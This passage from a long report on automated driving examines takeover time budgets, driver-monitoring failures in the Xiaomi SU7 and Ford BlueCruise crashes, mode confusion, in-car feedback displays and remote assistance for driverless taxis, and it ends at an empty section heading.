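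There is good evidence that giving drivers more time helps, but the evidence that too much time hurts is less certain. Of the 11 experiments tabulated in the review, most compared two or more time budgets, and their reports generally recommended one of the longer ones. One experiment tested budgets from three to 60 seconds and found ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Another tested two-step warnings and found that people liked a seven-second gap between the steps, but that with a nine-second gap they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. However, older drivers in a further study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

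Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a good takeover. If efficiency and comfort count, a long wait can lower the score even when driving is just as safe. The more serious worry is that drivers will learn to ignore repeated early requests, which would take weeks of use to test. An early notice to pay attention, followed later by the request to take over, might avoid this problem.

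### Fitting the time to the driver

An adaptive time budget would give each driver roughly the time they need at that moment. The car would predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. It might allow more time for someone holding a phone in heavy traffic than for someone already looking at an empty road.

In a 2025 study, Liang and colleagues had 57 drivers take over nine times each in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h until it was seven seconds from an earlier crash that blocked the lane, and the driver then had to steer around it. The researchers set the traffic at zero, ten or 20 vehicles per kilometre. Meanwhile, drivers did a memory task in which they pressed a button if a blue box was in the same place as it had been zero, one or two steps earlier.

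No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Drivers performed best when five or six seconds remained after their first input, which the paper suggests as the ideal buffer.

The experiment's design does not fully support that conclusion. Every driver had seven seconds, so only those who responded within one or two had five or six left. They may have done well because they were quick and alert, rather than because of the time they had left. The experiment also could not show that a buffer longer than seven seconds brings no further benefit, since no driver could have one.

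Drivers also said how much time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. The researchers used their answers to derive a rule: the car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error against the drivers' stated preferences was 13% lower than that of a fixed seven seconds.

A longer fixed budget would have been a better comparison. Since drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, a fixed budget of eight or nine might have closed much of the gap without any adapting. The rule can also, oddly, give a slower driver less time. A driver predicted to need 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 in total, while one predicted to need 3.1 would get only 8.40. The researchers acknowledge that no driver in the experiment experienced an adapted budget.

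The idea is still sensible because takeover times vary widely. But the car has to predict the driver's response before it sends the request, and an error matters most for slow drivers, whom the system is meant to protect. In the 2026 review, Liang and colleagues consider steering wheel and pedal sensors well tested for this purpose. They describe cameras that track the driver's gaze as promising but sensitive to lighting, and wearable heart-rate sensors as prone to interference.

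Adaptive budgets are also limited by how early the sensors detect a hazard. If a hazard appears four seconds ahead and the driver needs eight, knowing this helps only if the car then slows or stops. Liang and colleagues limit their proposal to non-urgent situations, which excludes sudden hazards such as another car cutting in. A wrong prediction may also make it harder to assign blame, since a driver who responded too late could argue that the car had allowed too little time.

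### The Xiaomi crash

Level 2 systems do not guarantee the driver any minimum time to take over. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h in Anhui province, China, with its Level 2 motorway assistant switched on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car hit a concrete barrier, and three university students died.

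Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later. About eight minutes before the crash, the system had prompted the driver to hold the steering wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. One second later the driver had taken over, turning the wheel to the left and pressing the brake pedal to 31% of its travel. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

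The driver had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact and responded in about one, faster than the averages in almost all the experiments. At 116 km/h, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² after one second needs about 106 metres to stop. The car would have covered roughly 60 to 120 metres in two to four seconds, so even full braking might not have been enough to stop in time.

It would be wrong to blame the crash on a slow takeover. But the timeline does not show whether the driver was watching the road before the warning, as Level 2 requires, or when the barriers first became visible. It is also the manufacturer's own account. Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, which is a serious gap at roadworks.

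Regulation 157 would have required a Level 3 car at the same roadworks to issue a takeover request when it detected them, and to be able to stop for the blocked lane without the driver's help. The SU7's assistant did not have to meet either requirement. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because the system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations on motorways, and updated the software over the air. The recall notice did not mention the Anhui crash.

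## Keeping a level 2 driver watching the road

At Level 2, a warning may come late, as in the Xiaomi crash, or not at all. The driver's chance of avoiding a crash therefore depends heavily on whether they are already watching the road when something goes wrong. The driver has to keep checking a car that needs no correction on most journeys.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The research behind Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move one step round a blank dial every second. About a dozen times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than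 a quarter in each half-hour after that.

Those volunteers at least had something to catch every two or three minutes, while a Level 2 driver may go weeks without having to catch a serious error.

Mackworth's volunteers also had nothing else to do, whereas Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave theirs several jobs at once. In a simple flight simulation, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

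This is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually been right. Here it appeared only when other tasks competed for attention, so it may be a fairly sensible way of dividing attention that has bad results when the machine fails. It was also worst when the machine's reliability stayed constant, which is what carmakers aim for.

Neither experiment involved driving, and one road study complicates their findings. The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road-safety charity, timed drivers' responses to small extra signals, because slow responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention. Drivers appeared to work harder with Level 2 automation on than without it, so they may have been watching the road more closely. After six to eight weeks with the car, their effort fell, at least on undemanding roads. Drivers may supervise the automation carefully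 at first and relax with practice.

### What drivers do on real roads

*The effect of partial automation on driver attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) studied ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. Drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances lasted longer, and so did the longest total time they spent looking away in a run of closely spaced glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes people more willing to risk an unusually long look away, which an average can easily hide.

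For *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Right after switching on Autopilot, the owners looked down and at the centre screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Morando's group also found that drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% of the time with the automation on.

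Drivers may choose to switch the system on along easy stretches of road, where they would have looked away more anyway. Comparing the moments just before and after they switch it on largely controls for this, since the road is the same. Some drivers may switch Autopilot on because they want to pick up their phone, but they are still distracted while supervising it.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues followed ten volunteers who used a Volvo S90 as their own car for a month. They counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. Drivers were no more disengaged with the automation on than when driving by hand during the first two weeks, but they were more disengaged with it on during the last two. PropertyCasualty360 (2020), an insurance news site, reported that drivers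 became more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month. Much of the increase came from drivers taking their hands off the wheel, which is weaker evidence of inattention than using a phone.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second fortnight, while the third was highly distracted throughout. Drivers in the third group held a phone for 9.0% of their motorway driving, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other two.

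The NTSB takes this study as evidence that drivers do more things other than driving when the automation steers for longer without a break. Volvo had updated the car's software to steer more continuously, but the second group also had that update and held phones the least. The third group's training had stressed the benefits of the automation, and the phone figures also include time spent driving by hand. With nine or ten people per group, a few habitual phone users could account for much of the difference.

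These samples are small, and the drivers knew that cameras were filming them, but in every study they paid less attention with the automation on, at least after some practice. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and users of all three said they were more likely to do other things with the system on. According to the NTSB, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one system to 52% for another.

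It is much less clear how many extra crashes this inattention causes. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* was meant to provide the measurements of normal glances needed for such an estimate, based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off.

### Drivers who watch an obstacle and still hit it

A driver who is looking at the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this on a track. Participants supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag, and the participant's car did not react to it.

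The car's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and Victor and colleagues had explained the system's limits to some of them. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

The real figure may be lower, because people on a test track could reasonably assume that the researchers would keep them safe. But the experiment shows that drivers can look at a hazard and still not brake. A camera that tracks where drivers look can catch those who have stopped watching the road, but it can't confirm that the others are ready to act.

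### How a car checks its driver

Some Level 2 cars check whether the driver is holding the steering wheel by measuring torque, or twisting force, on it. This is a poor test of attention. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

The method also interrupts drivers who are behaving correctly. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 newcomers to Autopilot, who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car reminded them to apply force to the wheel 3,858 times in 12,161 miles, or about once every three miles. Where the footage showed the driver's hands, about half of the mildest alerts began with at least one hand already on the wheel. Drivers usually stopped the alert by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee.

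Touch sensors can detect a hand resting on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the driver's face can estimate eye and head direction, which is a closer measure of whether the driver is watching the road. BlueCruise uses a camera in hands-free mode and combines it with a torque sensor in the mode that requires hands on the wheel.

A gentle first alert after a lapse in attention is less likely to annoy or startle the driver, but it is also easy to ignore. In the Ford cars that crashed in 2024, the monitor acted once the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. It showed a message and sounded a chime, but delayed the chime by three seconds if the driver was looking at the instrument display. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the car added a continuous sound and a physical signal, and finally braked to 10 km/h or a stop.

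The Tesla in Mueller and colleagues' study also ended its alerts by slowing down, and then locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Losing a feature they want to use gives drivers who would ignore a chime a reason to respond. But the lockout comes only after a long lapse, so it does more to discourage the next lapse than to prevent a crash during the current one.

### San Antonio: an attentive driver, according to the monitor

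The Ford driver in San Antonio had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, so unfamiliarity with the car does not explain the crash. The road was straight and lit, and traffic was light. He had a clear line of sight to the stopped Honda for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk, which may be why the car had stopped there.

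BlueCruise warned the Ford driver twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. Before each warning, he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. The NTSB's analysis lists where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash. The right-hand column shows how far the car travelled at 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration | Distance covered |
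|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one. The factual part of the NTSB's report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds for all three road glances together, but in the itemised list 0.4 seconds is the length of the longest glance alone.

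Each of the driver's glances at the screen was within the usual guidance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, recommends that tasks on in-car screens should not require glances of more than two seconds. Ford's monitor also assessed each glance separately. Its timer reset whenever the camera recorded him looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds, so it never got past 1.6 seconds, short of the five-second threshold. The system therefore rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

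Glances that short may be enough to see an obvious hazard, but only if the driver expects one. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people could recognise a sudden danger from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of the dangers when only 1% did. A stopped car is even harder to recognise, because from a distance it looks much like a moving one until its image starts to grow.

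After the crash the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may well have believed it, since he had looked up three times in five seconds.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the camera's blind spot

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in another Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, and the car was doing about 72 mph where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers.

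The Ford hit the Elantra without braking and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver, who was standing beside it.

Ford's monitor recorded the woman as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a cabin camera picture from two seconds before impact showed her eyes open and facing forward, and her left hand holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone.

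Investigators had a test driver recreate her position in a parked Mach-E. The monitoring camera sits on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. When the test driver looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system recorded the driver as looking at the road.

The woman had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone where she did to avoid more alerts. That is plausible, but investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew the car.

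The driver's drinking makes the crash harder to interpret. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and she had also used cannabis. She might have looked up from her phone in time if she had been sober, but she might also have reacted too late even without the phone. Ford designed its monitor to detect distraction but not impairment or drowsiness, so it could not have helped with the drinking.

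Her speed also mattered, because at 71 mph the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra's position for about five seconds, before accounting for the car that swerved, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. Ford offered a function that follows speed limits, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise and could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

### What a stricter rule would have caught

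The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, sets tougher criteria for driver monitoring than Ford's system met.

| | Ford's monitor in the cars that crashed | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | No more than 10 seconds in total within 30 |
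| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under Ford's rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never get an alert. The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30, well over Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds.

That figure is probably a little high for the period it describes. The first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so most of the lapse that triggered it happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. Without that part, the figure is about 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit.

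Even so, a car that followed Euro NCAP's rule might not have warned him about his repeated glances. Two seconds of looking at the road would have restarted the count, and the surviving data do not show how long he looked at the road after each alert. The three-second limit on a single look would have brought both of his alerts forward by at least two seconds, although he went back to the screen within about three seconds of the second alert anyway.

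The criterion relevant to the Philadelphia crash is detecting a phone held high on the wheel. A system that met it should have had a good chance of detecting the driver's phone.

A driver who learned Euro NCAP's rules could still exploit them. If a two-second look at the road resets the count, the driver could look away for 2.9 seconds, watch the road for two, and repeat this for the whole journey. They would spend 59% of it looking away without an alert.

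### Whether better monitoring can make Level 2 work

There is a good case that these crashes happened more because the cars monitored their drivers poorly than because the driver's job is impossible. A passenger would have noticed within seconds that the San Antonio driver was reading a screen, or that the Philadelphia driver was holding up a phone. Better monitoring technology exists, and the European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and most of the drivers avoided the obstacle.

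Rules for Level 2 have also become stricter. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024 in countries that apply it, requires these systems to check that drivers stay engaged, escalate their alerts and lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to respond. But it lets a system wait five seconds before first alerting a driver to look back at the road, which is no quicker than Ford's system. The United States has no standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. It recommended similar changes to Ford, but it cannot compel NHTSA or Ford to act.

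Ratings put some pressure on makers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, checks whether a car detects a driver holding a phone-sized object and whether a weight on the wheel can defeat this monitoring. When it first published ratings for 14 Level 2 systems in March 2024, it gave 11 of them its lowest grade and none its highest. The NTSB reports that both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems.

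Better monitoring will help only if alerts change what drivers do. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Mueller and colleagues, who compared alert rates in the first and last weeks of a month with Autopilot.

| Alerts per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild alerts that went no further | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alerts became unpleasant. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 in the study. But as the weeks passed, drivers also looked away more and did other things more often. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. They had worked out roughly how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them, and these intervals are the "windows of opportunity" in the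 paper's title.

With 14 drivers and no comparison group, the study cannot show how they would have behaved without alerts, and they might have become even less attentive. But it suggests that people learn to satisfy whatever rule the car enforces. Autopilot required force on the steering wheel, so drivers learned to nudge it. Requiring drivers to look at the road should make them look at it more, which is an improvement even if some learn to time their glances.

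The NTSB also wants carmakers to design the automation so that drivers stay involved in the driving. In some cars the driver can steer along with the automation without switching it off. The car then holds its lane less precisely, and drivers who feel it wander slightly are less inclined to leave the steering to the automation. The NTSB cites research showing that this improves engagement, but only in systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any before the crash. Shared steering would be hard to sell alongside hands-free driving, which appeals to drivers because it gives them less to do.

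Better cameras and stricter timers would have given both BlueCruise drivers more warning that they were not watching the road. These measures would do little for drivers like the 21 in Victor and colleagues' experiment, who were already watching the road but needed to know that the car was not going to stop.

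## Showing the driver who is in control and what the car can see

A driver watching the road may still fail to step in if they are wrong about what the car is doing. For example, someone approaching a queue of traffic may wait for the cruise control to brake, without realising that it switched off a minute ago. Researchers call this mode confusion. The driver acts correctly for the mode they believe the car is in, but the car is in a different one.

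In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) also apply the term to drivers who know which mode is on but misunderstand what it requires of them.

### Five modes in one car

A single car may offer all of the following modes.

| Mode | What the car does | Driver's hands | Driver's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Nothing continuous | On the wheel | On the road |
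| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed | On the wheel | On the road |
| Level 2, hands-on | Steers and controls speed | On the wheel | On the road |
| Level 2, hands-free | Steers and controls speed | May come off | On the road |
| Level 3 | Does all the driving | May come off | May look away, but must respond to a request |

In the last three modes, the car keeps its lane and its distance in much the same way, although the driver's duties differ. Because the view through the windscreen doesn't change, the driver depends on an icon, a coloured light or the memory of pressing a button to know which rules apply.

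BMW's 7 Series combined the two most easily confused modes. BMW's *Road to autonomous driving*, a 2024 press release, announced the first approval of a Level 2 and a Level 3 system in the same car. Both systems let the driver let go of the wheel. Under Level 3, which worked in slow traffic, the driver could also read, write messages or watch videos, but under Level 2, which worked at higher speeds, the driver had to keep watching the road.

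Suppose a driver is watching a film in a traffic jam when the jam clears and the car requests a takeover. The driver takes the wheel, speeds up and switches on the Level 2 system. The car is steering itself again and the driver's hands are free, but going back to the film would now be dangerous. Turquoise lights on the steering wheel rim mark Level 3, so the driver has to notice that they are off.

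Ford's BlueCruise has two Level 2 modes, each with its own icon. According to the NTSB, the hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, and if the driver accelerates past that speed, the system switches to the hands-on mode. In either mode, automatic emergency braking and the function that follows speed limits can each be on or off, so there are eight possible combinations.

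The driver in the San Antonio crash seems to have handled switching between modes well. Ford's data cover about ten minutes of his trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash, and show several changes between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice the car went from hands-free to hands-on mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times it detected his hands within two seconds.

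But the icons did not show everything a driver needed to know. A driver could know exactly which mode was on and still not expect that, above 65 mph, the cruise control would ignore a stopped car.

### Sixteen drivers and three modes

Kim and colleagues observed mode confusion develop on a public road in Gothenburg. Sixteen people drove a Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes, using manual control, a hands-on Level 2 system and what they believed was a Level 3 system. In the Level 3 mode, a driver hidden in the back seat controlled the car. Participants received an introduction like one given at a dealership, and the instrument panel signalled each mode change with pictures and sound.

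| What happened | Occasions | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Unsure which mode followed a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is harmless, but switching Level 2 off by accident is more serious because the driver may think the car is still steering. The drivers who did this had touched the brake or held down the accelerator, and they did not understand the change even after they noticed it. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

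Two of the three drivers who were confused after a takeover request had been using Level 2 before Level 3, so they reasonably expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to manual driving. All three cases happened at the driver's first takeover request, so people may quickly learn that Level 3 is followed by manual driving. In an earlier survey by Kim's group, drivers preferred to go straight from Level 3 to manual driving, which suggests that a carmaker should choose one rule and keep to it.

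Not all of these errors are clearly mode confusion. On two of the 11 occasions when drivers let go in Level 2, their hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing the system. The drivers were new to the car, so the counts are weak evidence of how owners would behave after a year. But Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2. This supports the view that adding a mode reduces safety, even if each mode works well by itself.

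### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), Donald Norman argued that many accidents happened because machines gave people too little feedback about what the machines were doing, not because of automation itself.

One of Norman's examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell thousands of metres before the crew recovered control. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. A first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to fly straight would have mentioned it, and the crew could have looked for the cause while there was still time.

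Norman thought the automation of his day had an awkward intermediate level of intelligence, good enough to fly the plane but not to keep the crew informed as a colleague would. By this argument, a designer can improve takeovers by showing the person when the machine is having trouble, without changing how much the machine does.

### Displays of the car's uncertainty

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and one group saw a row of bars showing how well the car could cope. When they needed to take over, these drivers did so sooner than the group without the display, although they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the automation less.

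In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) contrast this with work by Johannes Beller and colleagues, who showed drivers a simple human-like symbol when the automation was uncertain. The symbol improved drivers' awareness of the situation and increased their trust.

The two results on trust need not conflict. Drivers should trust the car less when it is performing badly and more when it is performing well, so a good display could raise or lower average trust. In Helldin's study, the car was performing badly in snow. A symbol that appears only occasionally may reassure drivers when it is absent. Whether drivers take over in time is therefore a better test of a display than whether they trust the car more.

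Alexander Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while they did a visual search task in a simulator. The display led to safer takeovers, but it increased the drivers' workload and made them worse at the search task. This partly defeats the purpose of a Level 3 system, since people want it so that they can do something else.

Newer work has concentrated on what the display should show and how prominently. Colley and colleagues had 74 people rate simulated rides online over three days, as passengers in a Level 4 car. The display could mark the objects the car had detected, the paths it predicted for other vehicles and the path it planned to take. Software adjusted 16 settings, such as size and transparency, according to each person's ratings. Further adjustment on the second and third days improved ratings of trust, perceived safety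 and mental effort. But nobody had to take over, so the study doesn't show whether a display adjusted to people's preferences would help them act in time.

The same paper reviews an earlier experiment in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, but adding the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. More information therefore does not always improve feedback, particularly for a driver who has only a few seconds to read it.

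A larger limitation of these experiments is that researchers know when the simulated automation will struggle and can make the display reflect it. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and its software may classify an armchair as a car with high confidence. An uncertainty display should help with snow or fading lane markings, which the car can detect, but it would still reassure the driver when the automation fails without detecting a problem.

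A picture of what the car has detected could help drivers notice some silent failures. If a stopped vehicle is visible through the windscreen but missing from the screen, the driver has evidence that the car has not detected it. But the driver has to compare the two views, and at 120 km/h the car travels 33 metres during a one-second look at the instrument panel. The picture can also mislead, because detecting a vehicle doesn't always lead to braking. Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore some stationary vehicles even after detecting them, so a driver would also need to see whether the car was going to brake.

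Norman's argument therefore holds best when the machine has useful information and doesn't give it to the driver. It explains less about the drivers in Victor and colleagues' track experiment who hit an obstacle they were watching, because that car had no warning to give them.

### Lights, sounds and vibration

Drivers also have to notice the feedback. In a road study that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers accidentally switched off the automation and did not notice, even though the car signalled the change with an icon and a sound. Drivers in that study often recognised a change of mode by the car's speed.

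A small icon works only if the driver looks at it. Honda's Level 3 car has a much larger signal. Hua and colleagues report that the car lights up the steering wheel, the top of the navigation screen and the glovebox area, and that all the indicator lights turn orange and blink when the driver must take over. A driver looking at a phone could notice the blinking out of the corner of an eye, though bright sunlight would make it harder to see.

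Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking, but it competes with music, conversation and the car's other chimes. Vibration is harder to confuse with those, but the driver has to be touching the part that vibrates, so a vibrating seat still works when the driver's hands are off the steering wheel, while a vibrating wheel does not. Zhang and colleagues' review found that drivers responded faster to takeover requests that used sound or vibration than to those that were only visual.

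Combining signals can get a driver's attention sooner without helping them decide what to do. Bastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people in a simulator takeover requests by sound, by seat vibration or by both. Drivers touched the wheel sooner with both than with vibration alone, but they did not brake or change lanes significantly sooner. Some signals came from the left or right, but most drivers never realised that the direction meant anything.

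Two-stage warnings are meant to give the driver time for that decision. The first signal prompts the driver to look up and prepare, and the second is the cue to take over. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, note that a very early warning can seem less urgent or become easy to ignore.

Their own experiment used the smell of peppermint as the early signal. In one condition, the experimenter's cue to release the scent came three seconds before the takeover sound, and participants reported smelling it in two of eight trials. When the cue came with the sound, they reported it in eight of 13. The results show that drivers may not notice a warning even when the system issues it on schedule. They cannot show which timing is better, because equipment problems left only 33 usable trials across all conditions and nobody measured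 when the scent reached the driver.

Each added signal also competes with the others for the driver's attention. Drivers learn to silence frequent alerts without thinking, as the Tesla drivers did with their steering wheel reminders. A takeover request is easier to dismiss when the car uses the same chime for a lapsed subscription or a lost lane marking.

### Names, manuals and training

Before they see any warning, drivers form a mental model of what the car can do and how it will behave, and the product's name contributes to it. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

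Owners judge what their car can do by more than its name. In the survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, users of Super Cruise were more comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving than users of Autopilot were. Perhaps being able to take their hands off the wheel influences drivers more than the name does. Changing a name is easy, and some regulators have acted. In April 2025, for example, China told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving". But a better name will not correct what drivers conclude from months of smooth driving.

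Manuals have the same weakness and can also omit limitations. Ford's manual warned that the car had limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night and that its cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it did not specifically mention stationary vehicles. The NTSB treats manuals and dealership demonstrations as only a first step, because drivers revise their understanding of the system as they use it and may learn to trust it on easy roads.

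Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) gave 51 people a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Limits that people had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models of the system. Drivers are therefore likely to forget training that covers only rare failures, because they seldom encounter those failures in a reliable car.

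The effects of practice may last longer than those of reading. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. A driver could experience a failure safely in a simulator or on a test track, but repeating this for millions of owners would be expensive, and someone who borrows the car would still be untrained. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn in *Considering human/machine interactions* that people who rent or borrow a car may follow habits from their own car and leave a task to automation that the other car lacks.

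The car can also change after its owner has learned to use it. From August 2024, BMW offered the hands-free Level 2 system as a free addition to Level 3 cars it had already delivered. Those owners had learned that hands-free driving meant they could look away, but the new mode required them to keep watching the road. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the next version of Ford's BlueCruise, due in 2027, will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp. It will handle more of the journey than the current system, but the driver will still have to supervise all of it.

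## Using remote staff instead of the person in the car

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to hand control to, so its operator employs people elsewhere to help when the software cannot determine what to do. These taxis are Level 4 vehicles, so they should still reach safety by themselves if no help comes.

Remote staff can help in two ways. In remote assistance, they respond to a request from the car with information or advice, and the software keeps driving. In remote driving, they steer and brake over a network while watching video from the car's cameras.

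In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its staff can only advise, and that a truck follows their advice only if it is safe to do so. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave much the same answer. Tesla also lets staff drive a robotaxi as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of its reply it had used it only in training.

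Remote driving is much more sensitive to network delay. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, data take about 300 milliseconds to travel from a Motional car to the company's staff and 80 to travel back. If staff steered over that link, a car doing 30 mph would cover about five metres during the round trip, not counting the person's reaction time.

### One request, step by step

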